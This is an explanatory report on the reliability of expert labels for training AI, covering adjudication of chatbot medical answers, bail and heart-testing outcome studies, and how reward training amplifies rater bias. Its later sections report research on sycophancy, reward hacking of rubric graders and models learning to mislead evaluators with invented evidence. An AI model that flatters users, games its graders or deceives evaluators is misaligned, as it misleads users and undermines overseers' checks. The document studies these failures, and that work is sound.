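Reviewing prose is harder. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and divided them into short sections. The first-pass annotators, who were medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers, unanimously marked only 6 of the 1,741 sections as containing an error.

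The researchers then had GPT-5 look for errors that the annotators had missed. They sent 834 suspect sections to medical experts and fact-checkers for adjudication, and the fact-checkers had to find published evidence. The table shows how often two reviewers of the same section agreed.

| Reviewers | Both found an error | Both found no error | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 2% | 82% | 16% |
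| Medical experts | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Fact-checkers | 58% | 9% | 33% |

Much of this reversal comes from what each group saw. The annotators read every section, but the adjudicators read only those that already looked suspect. The adjudicators also saw comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before they gave their final verdicts, and some adjudicators found an error only after reading those comments. Some also counted missing information and false citations as errors, although the annotators' instructions largely excluded both.

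These differences do not explain everything. In 35% of their first judgements, made before they saw any comments, the medical experts reported a major error that at least one annotator or GPT-5 had missed. Cecil and Freedman also had experts review sections of another medical dataset, MedExpert, that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset's annotators had not marked. The experts found errors in 78% of these sections, although they used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's annotators had.

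GPT-5's apparent accuracy depended heavily on the choice of labels. When the answer key contained only the annotators' unanimous labels, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. Adding the adjudicators' verdicts raised the figure to 90%. The second figure is probably too high, because GPT-5's reports influenced which sections the adjudicators saw.

### Who checks the adjudicator?

The medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections that two of them reviewed, but they reported errors so often that chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05).

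A developer can check for this by mixing unquestioned labels and planted errors into the adjudicator's cases, and hiding earlier comments until the adjudicator has ruled. In Cecil and Freedman's study, about 900 sections never went to adjudication. If the experts had found errors in even 5% of them, that would have added about 45 errors missed by all the earlier checks.

Adjudicators can make the same mistakes as the raters, so a pharmacist with a drug reference would be a better check on a panel of doctors than another doctor.

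Ye and colleagues recommend saving experts' time for the labels on which automated checks disagree most. This is a good way to find many errors quickly, but it does not show how many remain among the other labels. A developer who does not yet know how good the labels are should first pay for a closer review of a random sample.

Suppose adjudicators review 200 randomly chosen labels and 30 planted errors, spending 15 minutes on each. At $180 an hour, the highest rate Outlier advertises to doctors, this would cost about $10,350. If they reject 20 of the 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 6% to 15%. If they also miss 6 of the 30 planted errors, the true rate is probably higher than 10%.

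The developer can use the adjudicators' written reasons to decide which further checks, if any, to pay for. If most of the rejected labels favoured the longer answer, the developer should run altered pairs next. If several involved the same drug interaction, searching for every label that mentions those drugs would be cheaper than reviewing another random sample.

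## Checking labels against what happened afterwards

Adjudicators can share the raters' mistakes, but a patient can have a heart attack even if every doctor expected otherwise. Later outcomes can therefore expose an error that every expert makes. Economists have used outcomes in this way to test the decisions of judges and emergency doctors. However, an expert's decision often determines which outcomes can be observed.

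### The outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The court records when a released defendant fails to return, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned. Court records therefore contain selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only for cases where the expert made a certain decision.

Jailed defendants appear in court only because they are in custody, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. A model trained on their appearances would wrongly learn that they were safe to release. Money can also affect which defendants have an outcome to check, because, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes, a defendant may or may not pay the bail a judge sets.

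Released defendants may not show how jailed defendants with similar files would have behaved, because the judge may have jailed people for reasons the files leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. A judge releases 60, of whom 9 (15%) miss their court date, and jails the 40 who seemed evasive at the hearing. If evasiveness is a real sign of risk, more than 15% of the 40 would have missed court; otherwise, about 15% would have. We can't tell from the files which is true, because they don't record how anyone behaved at the hearing. *Man and machine* (2026) states the general rule that if judges use information missing from the data, released and jailed defendants are not random samples of the same population.

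Filling the gap with 15% would also bias the comparison against the judge, because it assumes the judge learned nothing useful at the hearing. Whether that is true is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared bail judges in New York City to avoid some of the guesswork about what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for the kind of defendant a stricter judge would have jailed.

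Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the stricter one releases 800. The researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the risk an algorithm predicted, and work out what would have happened if the riskiest 100 had been in jail.

| Who decides | Released | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 126 |
| Stricter judge | 800 | 104 |
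| Lenient judge, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 86 |

The stricter judge prevented 22 missed court dates by jailing 100 more people. The algorithm would have prevented 40 by jailing the same number of people. Every outcome in the calculation is on record, so it doesn't depend on guesses about how jailed people would have behaved.

The comparison can show that an algorithm would choose better when jailing more people, but not that it could safely release the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

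Kleinberg and colleagues report that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and that 56.3% of those released failed to appear. In separate simulations, using the algorithm's ranking cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, and cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The 41.9% figure is less certain than the comparison between judges, because it depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done.

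### Testing the wrong patients for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a blocked heart artery. They can order a stress test, which makes the heart work harder, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. Both are expensive, and catheterisation can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a missed blockage can kill the patient.

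In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. They then checked its predictions on patients who were not in the training data.

Over-testing was fairly easy to measure because every tested patient has a result. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life gained. But in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, each year gained cost about $1.35 million. Of all tests, 62% cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common cutoff for cost-effectiveness.

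Under-testing was harder to establish because untested patients have no test result. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. Taken literally, the model's predictions implied that testing the other high-risk patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added ECG recordings, which had been available to doctors but not to the model, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients, so doctors had often been right to disagree with the model.

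The researchers therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, which made up 0.15% of untested patients, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk exceeds 2%.

Among high-risk untested patients who had not had an ECG, 4.3% died or had a serious heart problem. A doctor who suspects a blockage will normally order an ECG, even for a frail patient, because it is cheap and harmless. For many of these patients, then, the doctors seem to have missed the risk, rather than recognised it and decided that the patient was too frail for treatment.

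The last piece of evidence came from differences between hospital shifts. Some triage teams' patients were more likely to be tested, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing had no significant effect. Attributing these results to testing assumes that the shifts treated similar patients and differed in no other way that affected survival. Patients' age, sex and income were similar across shifts, although predicted risk was very slightly higher on the shifts that tested more.

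Doctors also made some of the same errors. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test, and a second doctor would probably have given chest pain too much weight as well. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224.

Telling doctors to be stricter would not help either. The table compares the quarter of shifts with the least testing to the quarter with the most.

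| | Lowest-testing shifts | Highest-testing shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk patients tested | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest-risk patients tested | 5.8% | 32.3% |

Staff on the low-testing shifts avoided many wasteful tests but also skipped most of the valuable ones. They had a higher threshold for testing but were no better at telling who needed a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found both over-testing and under-testing in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, though those records lacked ECGs and shift times.

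### When a judge's mistakes can be proved

A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, noticed something that is not in the file, or considered missing court more serious for some defendants than for others. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when a researcher can rule out the last two explanations.

The first result is negative. Without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions fits a judge who predicts risk perfectly well. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Rambachan shows that two assumptions together make mistakes detectable:

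1. Some facts about a defendant, such as having missed court before, affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds a missed court date.
2. The researcher can put a ceiling on how many jailed defendants would have missed court.

Under the first assumption, a judge should apply the same risk threshold to all defendants who are alike in the ways that affect the judge's preferences. Everyone the judge releases should be below the threshold, and everyone the judge jails should be above it. For any two groups of such defendants, this means that

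failure rate of those released in one group ≤ highest possible failure rate of those jailed in the other

The judge can use any private information and choose any threshold, and this will still hold if the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate.

The ceiling comes from comparing judges again. Take a group of defendants with low predicted risk. Lenient judges release 90% of them, and 10% of those released miss court, which is 9% of the whole group. Even if all the jailed defendants would have missed court too, the rate for the whole group could not exceed 19%. A stricter judge releases 60% of a similar group, and 8% of those miss court, or 4.8% of the group. At most 14.2% of the group can therefore be jailed defendants who would have missed court, and since this judge jailed 40%, their failure rate is at most

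(19% − 4.8%) / 40% = 35.5%

If the same judge also releases people from a high-risk group and 45% of them miss court, the judge has made a mistake. Jailing some of those high-risk defendants and releasing the same number of jailed low-risk defendants would have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people.

Rambachan applied this test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who heard 243,118 cases in total. The results depend on which characteristics the test allows judges to care about for their own sake. The table corrects for the chance of false alarms when testing 25 judges.

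| What may affect the judge's preferences | Judges whose decisions failed the test |
|---|---|
| No characteristics of the defendant | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 (32%) |

Rambachan summarises this as at least 20% of the city's judges making systematic mistakes, but the test covered fewer than a tenth of the 265 judges in the main sample. A judge who passes may still make mistakes, because the ceilings are loose. The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

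Rambachan also simulated replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's. Replacing only the decisions about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk was never worse than keeping all the judges' decisions, on a measure that combines missed court dates with the number of people jailed. It was up to 20% better in the worst case the data allowed. Replacing every decision could make the result up to 25% worse. Perhaps judges learn things at hearings that matter more in ordinary cases than in extreme ones.

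### Do experts have other goals?

The main objection to all these studies is that an expert who does badly on the recorded outcome may have been aiming at something else. A judge might release a risky defendant who has small children to look after. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem "omitted payoffs".

One reply is to study decisions with a narrow legal purpose. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return to court, so other goals should matter less there than in sentencing. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked outcomes beyond the main one and found that the algorithm's ranking could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared mainly about violence or racial equality would therefore still have reason to prefer it.

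But judges may have goals that the law doesn't mention. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have protected judges' reputations, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice has an excuse if that person commits a violent crime.

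Fear of blame could undermine Rambachan's first assumption. A judge might mind a missed court date more if the defendant had missed one before, because critics would ask why the judge took the chance. But this should make judges especially harsh towards high-risk defendants, and Rambachan found that they reacted too little to risk.

In the heart-attack study, the same hospital tested many low-risk patients and overlooked high-risk ones who later died. Financial motives do not easily explain this combination. A doctor who earned money from each test would test too many patients, and one who wanted to save the hospital money might test too few.

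A developer also needs to know which goal the outcome leaves out. The developer may want the system to learn from judges who release some parents for the sake of their children, but won't want it to copy judges who jail people to avoid bad headlines, even if those judges estimated every risk correctly. In the second case, premise 2 would hold because the judges could assess the objective, but premise 3 would fail because their choices reflected a different goal.

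### Trusting experts where they agree

Sometimes the experts are right and the recorded outcome is too narrow. American child-abuse hotlines use algorithms to help staff decide which calls a social worker should investigate. The algorithms predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out that many children are in danger even though their families can be helped without being separated. A model trained on removals would treat those calls as low-risk, much as the model trained on health-care costs underrated the needs of Black patients.

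The researchers suggest learning from experts' decisions where experts consistently agree, and from outcomes everywhere else. Usually only one worker handles each call, so the method has to infer agreement:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions from the case files.
2. Select the cases where the model is nearly certain of the decision, for example at least 95% sure.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. Drop cases where the prediction depends heavily on one or a few workers, since it may reflect their personal habits.
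4. In the remaining cases, use the workers' decision as the label. In all other cases, use the recorded outcome.
5. Train the final model on the combined labels.

In tests on hotline data, the method significantly improved precision on high-risk cases that the removal label had missed, meaning that a larger share of the cases it flagged as high-risk were correctly flagged.

The method can also help when selective labels leave no outcomes at all for some kind of case. If doctors test one in ten patients of a certain type, a statistician can count each tested patient ten times to represent the rest. This is impossible if doctors never test such patients. But doctors who never order a test may have good reason to think it unnecessary, and De-Arteaga and colleagues use that judgement as the missing label. Their method needs experts to agree, unlike the approach of Kleinberg and colleagues, which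 relied on differences between judges.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that an earlier version of the method assumes that cases experts consistently reject would have had negative outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the decisions alone whether consistent experts are correct. They prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate as the outcomes if, among the selected cases, the experts' decisions match the true objective at least as often as the recorded outcomes do. Suppose the method selects 1,000 cases in which the recorded outcome is right 80% of the time. The new labels remove 100 errors if the experts are right 90% of the time, but add 100 if a shared bias means the experts are right only 70% of the time.

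The method filters out some biases. If workers investigate 70% of calls about one ethnic group and 50% of similar calls about another, their decisions about both groups are too unpredictable for the method to use in place of the outcome. It also filters out a prejudice that only one or two workers hold. But a bias is most likely to get through when almost every expert shares it. For example, if nearly all doctors sent home patients whose only symptom was nausea, the method would record those patients as not needing a test.

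De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model gives a positive prediction for different groups, such as ethnic minorities. A large gap is a warning, but it could reflect a real difference in need. For the nausea patients, a better check would be to find out how many of the untested patients later had heart attacks, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did.

### Outcomes for chatbot answers

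Judges and emergency doctors make decisions that take effect, but a doctor who labels chatbot answers usually has no patient, so there is no outcome to collect. The clinicians on MOOVE and the lawyers in JudgmentBench gave only opinions, and nobody followed a patient or client to see whether the preferred answer had led to a better result. To test labels against outcomes, developers would have to collect both in settings where people act on the answers.

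Selective labels would be a problem there too. If a doctor compares two drafts and sends the patient the better one, nobody learns how the patient would have fared with the other. A hospital could get around this with a small experiment in which the doctor records a preference and marks whether each draft is acceptable. If both are, a computer chooses at random which one to send. If the measured outcome were no better with the preferred drafts, the doctors' preferences would contain little information about it. The experiment could not test drafts that doctors considered unacceptable, just as the bail study could not test the release of people whom every judge jailed.

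The comparison would also need many patients if the outcome were rare. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a serious bleed after receiving the preferred draft and 1% after receiving the other. The hospital would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. More common outcomes, such as unplanned return visits, would require fewer patients but would be weaker measures of serious harm.

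Differences between doctors could provide evidence without an experiment. If a hospital randomly assigns AI drafts to doctors for approval, some doctors might approve 90% and others 70%. Comparing their patients' outcomes would show the effect of sending drafts that a stricter doctor might have rewritten. As in the study of hospital shifts, the comparison would be fair only if the strict and lenient doctors cared for their patients equally well in other ways.

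Rambachan's test would be harder to adapt because it requires a feature that affects only the expert's estimate of risk. Answer length doesn't qualify, because a doctor may reasonably prefer a short answer that the patient will read to the end. A developer who assumed it did could mistake that preference for an error about safety.

Legal outcomes are even harder to use for checking labels, because so much besides the advice affects them. A legal aid office could randomly choose between two acceptable drafts of a letter to a landlord and record whether the tenant kept the home. With enough tenants, strong and weak cases would be spread about evenly between the two drafts. This would be harder to do with merger contracts, because a dispute may not arise for years and few deals are similar enough to compare.

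## How training enlarges a bias in the labels

Premise 5 is that a system trained to win experts' votes also serves the objective. A bias that hardly matters in one vote can become serious in training, because training repeatedly favours whatever scores highest. Best-of-n selection, the simplest way to use a reward model, shows how. A language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer.

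### A small model of selection

Suppose each answer has a quality, q, and a surface feature, s, such as how confident it sounds. The two vary independently, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters reward the feature, but it harms the objective:

raters' score = q + w × s

objective = q − c × s

Three steps give the effect of selection:

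1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + w²). The best of n scores is on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from the standard normal curve. For 16 answers, m is about 1.77.
2. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from the feature. On average, each point of score brings 1/(1 + w²) points of quality and w/(1 + w²) points of the feature.
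3. Multiplying the winner's score by these fractions, and subtracting the harm, gives

change in objective = (1 − cw)/√(1 + w²) × m(n)

With w at 0.5 and 16 answers, the winner has 1.58 points of quality and 0.79 points of the feature. If the feature is harmless (c = 0), the objective improves by 1.58, a little less than the 1.77 the developer would get if raters ignored the feature. If each point of the feature lowers the objective by one point (c = 1), the gain halves to 0.79. If each point lowers it by three (c = 3), the objective falls by 0.79, and the developer would do better to pick an answer at random.

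| Answers to choose from | Change if c = 0 | Change if c = 1 | Change if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 | −1.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | −1.45 |

The number of answers affects only m(n), which always grows. Selection helps if cw is below 1 and harms if cw is above 1. In the harmful case, choosing from more answers makes the result worse, because the developer can find more extreme cases of the harmful feature. The raters' score does not reveal this harm, since with 16 answers it rises by 1.97 in all three columns.

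If extra length is useful, c is negative and clinicians' preference for longer answers is not a bias. For example, if c is −0.5 and w is 0.5, the raters' score equals the objective and selection works perfectly. A developer therefore needs to know both c and w, but cannot determine either from votes alone.

### When the true score rises and then falls

Most experiments on this problem use general questions. The same arithmetic applies to medicine and law, but w and c may be larger or smaller there.

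Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation, which means raising the score on a proxy past the point where the objective still improves. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the part of the human raters and supplied the "true" score. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and used them to select or train answers. The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed

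true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the distance from the starting model, which here is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. The researchers fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

In the small model above, the objective can't rise and then fall, because harm grows linearly. Gao and colleagues similarly show that if a reward model's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise, the true score should never fall. The objective does rise and then fall when harm accelerates. Suppose answers of average length are best, and the harm is 1.5 times the square of the distance from that average. With w still at 0.5, the objective improves by 0.76 when selecting from 4 answers and 0.86 from 16, but by only 0.60 from 100 and almost nothing from 1,000. The gain shrinks because selecting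 from more answers eventually finds very long ones, which do much more harm than slightly long ones.

In this experiment, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

More labels also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support. It grows roughly with

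√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the permitted distance from the starting model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and they conclude that training resembles picking the best of many normal draws using noisy votes.

In both studies, the labels came from the same model that defined the true score. The labels could be noisy but had no bias, and the reward models were imperfect because they learned from limited data. A bias that all raters share is a different problem, because a reward model trained on more labels copies it more accurately.

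### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Suppose a patient on warfarin writes that ibuprofen must be safe because shops sell it without a prescription. Raters who share this belief, or who find agreement kinder, pick the answer that agrees with the patient over the one that corrects the mistake 62% of the time, which is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.5. Before training, the model agrees with the patient 20% of the time.

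In the ideal form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(gap/τ), where gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for disagreeing, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| τ | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

A preference of 62% can therefore become near-certain behaviour, as it did with the names in the BA-DPO experiment. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the preference before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, a τ of 0.25 would have raised that to just 7%.

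Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Best-of-n selection increases agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest scores. Under hard selection, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can win even if correcting answers score better on average.

To measure how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy increased as the researchers selected from more answers. On the others it decreased, so selection strengthened whichever tendency the reward model already had.

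Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the warfarin example, the right amount is 0.5, which returns agreement to 20%. They did not test the remedy, and it requires the developer to know which beliefs are false. They also suspect that raters reward agreement most when judging answers to questions they wrote themselves, because those answers respond to the raters' own misconceptions. MedArena, where clinicians vote on answers to their own questions, would be a good place to test this.

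*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. The result is some direct evidence of sycophancy in medicine, but it does not show how much of that sycophancy came from biased labels.

### Reward models can exaggerate a preference

A reward model may also be more biased than its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used pairs of responses altered to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters on 39.4% of pairs.

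Jargon is the clearest example. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Yet the reward models' preferences differed from people's on more than half of the altered pairs that tested jargon, though their preferences for lists mostly matched. The human raters were mainly crowd workers, and doctors might react differently to medical jargon. But the reward model's w is the one that matters in the selection model, so a developer who finds only a slight bias among doctors should still measure the reward model's bias separately.

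The researchers then retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the unwanted features. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but their disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Suppose raters give length and a confident tone a weight of 0.5 each. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then 1.44 above average in quality and 0.72 above average in confidence. If the developer removes length from the score, quality rises to 1.58, but confidence also rises, to 0.79, because it now accounts for a larger share of the differences in score. The correction is still worthwhile unless false confidence is very harmful.

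The side effect can be larger when the two features are linked. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small language model with a reward that deducted points for length. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
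| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty worked as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model expressed more confidence and got more open-ended questions wrong. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages qualifications such as "if your kidneys are healthy", because they make answers longer. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy about where they had started, so the penalty caused both problems.

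A fixed set of test answers can miss this kind of failure, because the trained model writes answers unlike those in the set. The researchers prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select new answers or to train a model to write them, then checking those answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy.

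### Did training on approval make errors harder to catch?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model could make people worse at judging its answers. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten for a program, and earned more when they were right. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

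| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy had barely improved, but evaluators approved their work more often. Wrong answers about the stories contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests.

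Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind them and found that the training software had cut the stories short. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it.

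They re-ran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They did not repeat the other two versions or the study with human evaluators, so nobody has shown whether people would still accept more wrong answers after the fixes.

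Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products that learned from the feedback of users rather than paid raters. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

The missing story also resembles a real problem in expert labelling. A doctor who votes within a minute, or without the patient's notes, may be unable to check an answer and can only judge how convincing it sounds. Training improved accuracy when the reward model could check the facts. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 2, because training on votes is safer when the voters had the information they needed.

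### Rubric-based rewards in medicine

Rubrics list what a good answer must contain, which might make them harder to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on medical questions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 12,519 questions, using another language model to check its answers against each rubric. They ran the training twice, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models then checked their grading.

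| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that wrongly credited a criterion, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected, during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at 0.293, then lost a quarter of its gain | 0.316 at the end, its highest point |

The first two rows use different denominators, so the jump from 10.3% to 39% does not by itself measure growth. But the graders' error rates before training were little help in predicting that one grader would become much easier to exploit than the other.

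The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that warned about bleeding without listing the signs that need urgent care. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point instead of the required one.

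The developer could not use the training score to decide when to stop, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. The researchers found a better signal. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how probable those answers would be if the model had not seen the rubric. As long as this probability keeps rising, the model is still learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four runs, two on medicine and two on science, the probability peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did.

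The stronger grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the answers of the model trained with this grader, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Many criteria give marks for including a point, so a model can gain marks by adding claims, and it loses none for a false claim that no criterion covers. In the selection model, the number of claims would be the feature s, and the errors that come with them would be the resulting harm.

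These results are more relevant to medical AI than results from general tasks, but all the judges were language models. This panel of judges agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other. Doctors did not compare the original and trained models' answers, and no patients acted on them.

### Reward models for legal answers

In law, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) replaced an overall preference with a fixed order of priorities. The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question using ten passages of legal text. In some cases, the researchers had removed the passage needed to answer.

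If the passages contain the answer, the researchers compare two responses on these points in order, and the first difference decides the winner:

1. Whether the response attempts an answer
2. Whether the passages support it (grounding)
3. Whether its legal conclusion is correct
4. Whether it includes the essential conditions and exceptions

If the needed passage is missing, a response that declines to answer ranks above one that tries to answer. Dropping ties left 1,220 of the 3,600 pairs.

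Under this rule, a polished style can't make up for an unsupported claim. But because support comes before correctness, a fully supported answer with the wrong conclusion ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported detail. A law firm might reasonably put correctness first, particularly if its legal database is out of date.

Differences in response length caused problems even without human raters. Responses that declined to answer were often shorter than the unsupported answers they beat, while complete answers were often longer than incomplete ones. One 8-billion-parameter model picked the right response in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% after training on the legal pairs. When the researchers rewrote responses to make each pair closer in length, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general, non-legal pairs raised it to 84.9%, 25.6 points above the untrained model.

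The same model also improved on questions about American housing law, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Its gain on American bar exam questions, from 56.4% to 60.7%, was small enough to be due to chance. Two other models improved by less than three points on either test.

The preference labels came from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, not from lawyers. Franzone and colleagues had several other models label the same responses. Pairs rebuilt from those labels had the same winner 91.7% of the time and the opposite winner 1.2% of the time. This agreement shows that the labels are reliable, but the models could share a blind spot, as the AI graders of the Thai bar exam essays did.

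The risk differs between the four points. Experts wrote the reference answers, so the judges could check conclusions against them. A shared error seems more likely in deciding which exceptions are essential, because that takes more legal judgement. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still need to validate the labels. A Victorian criminal lawyer could review a random sample, along with some planted errors such as a missing exception.

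In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose using such a sample to correct the rest. They tested their method on general tasks such as summarising text. As a simplified example, suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, and lawyers who review a sample of the same pairs pick it in 60%. The method subtracts the 10-point difference during training. But if the longer answer is better only half the time, the lawyers' own 10-point bias remains, because the method treats their labels as correct.

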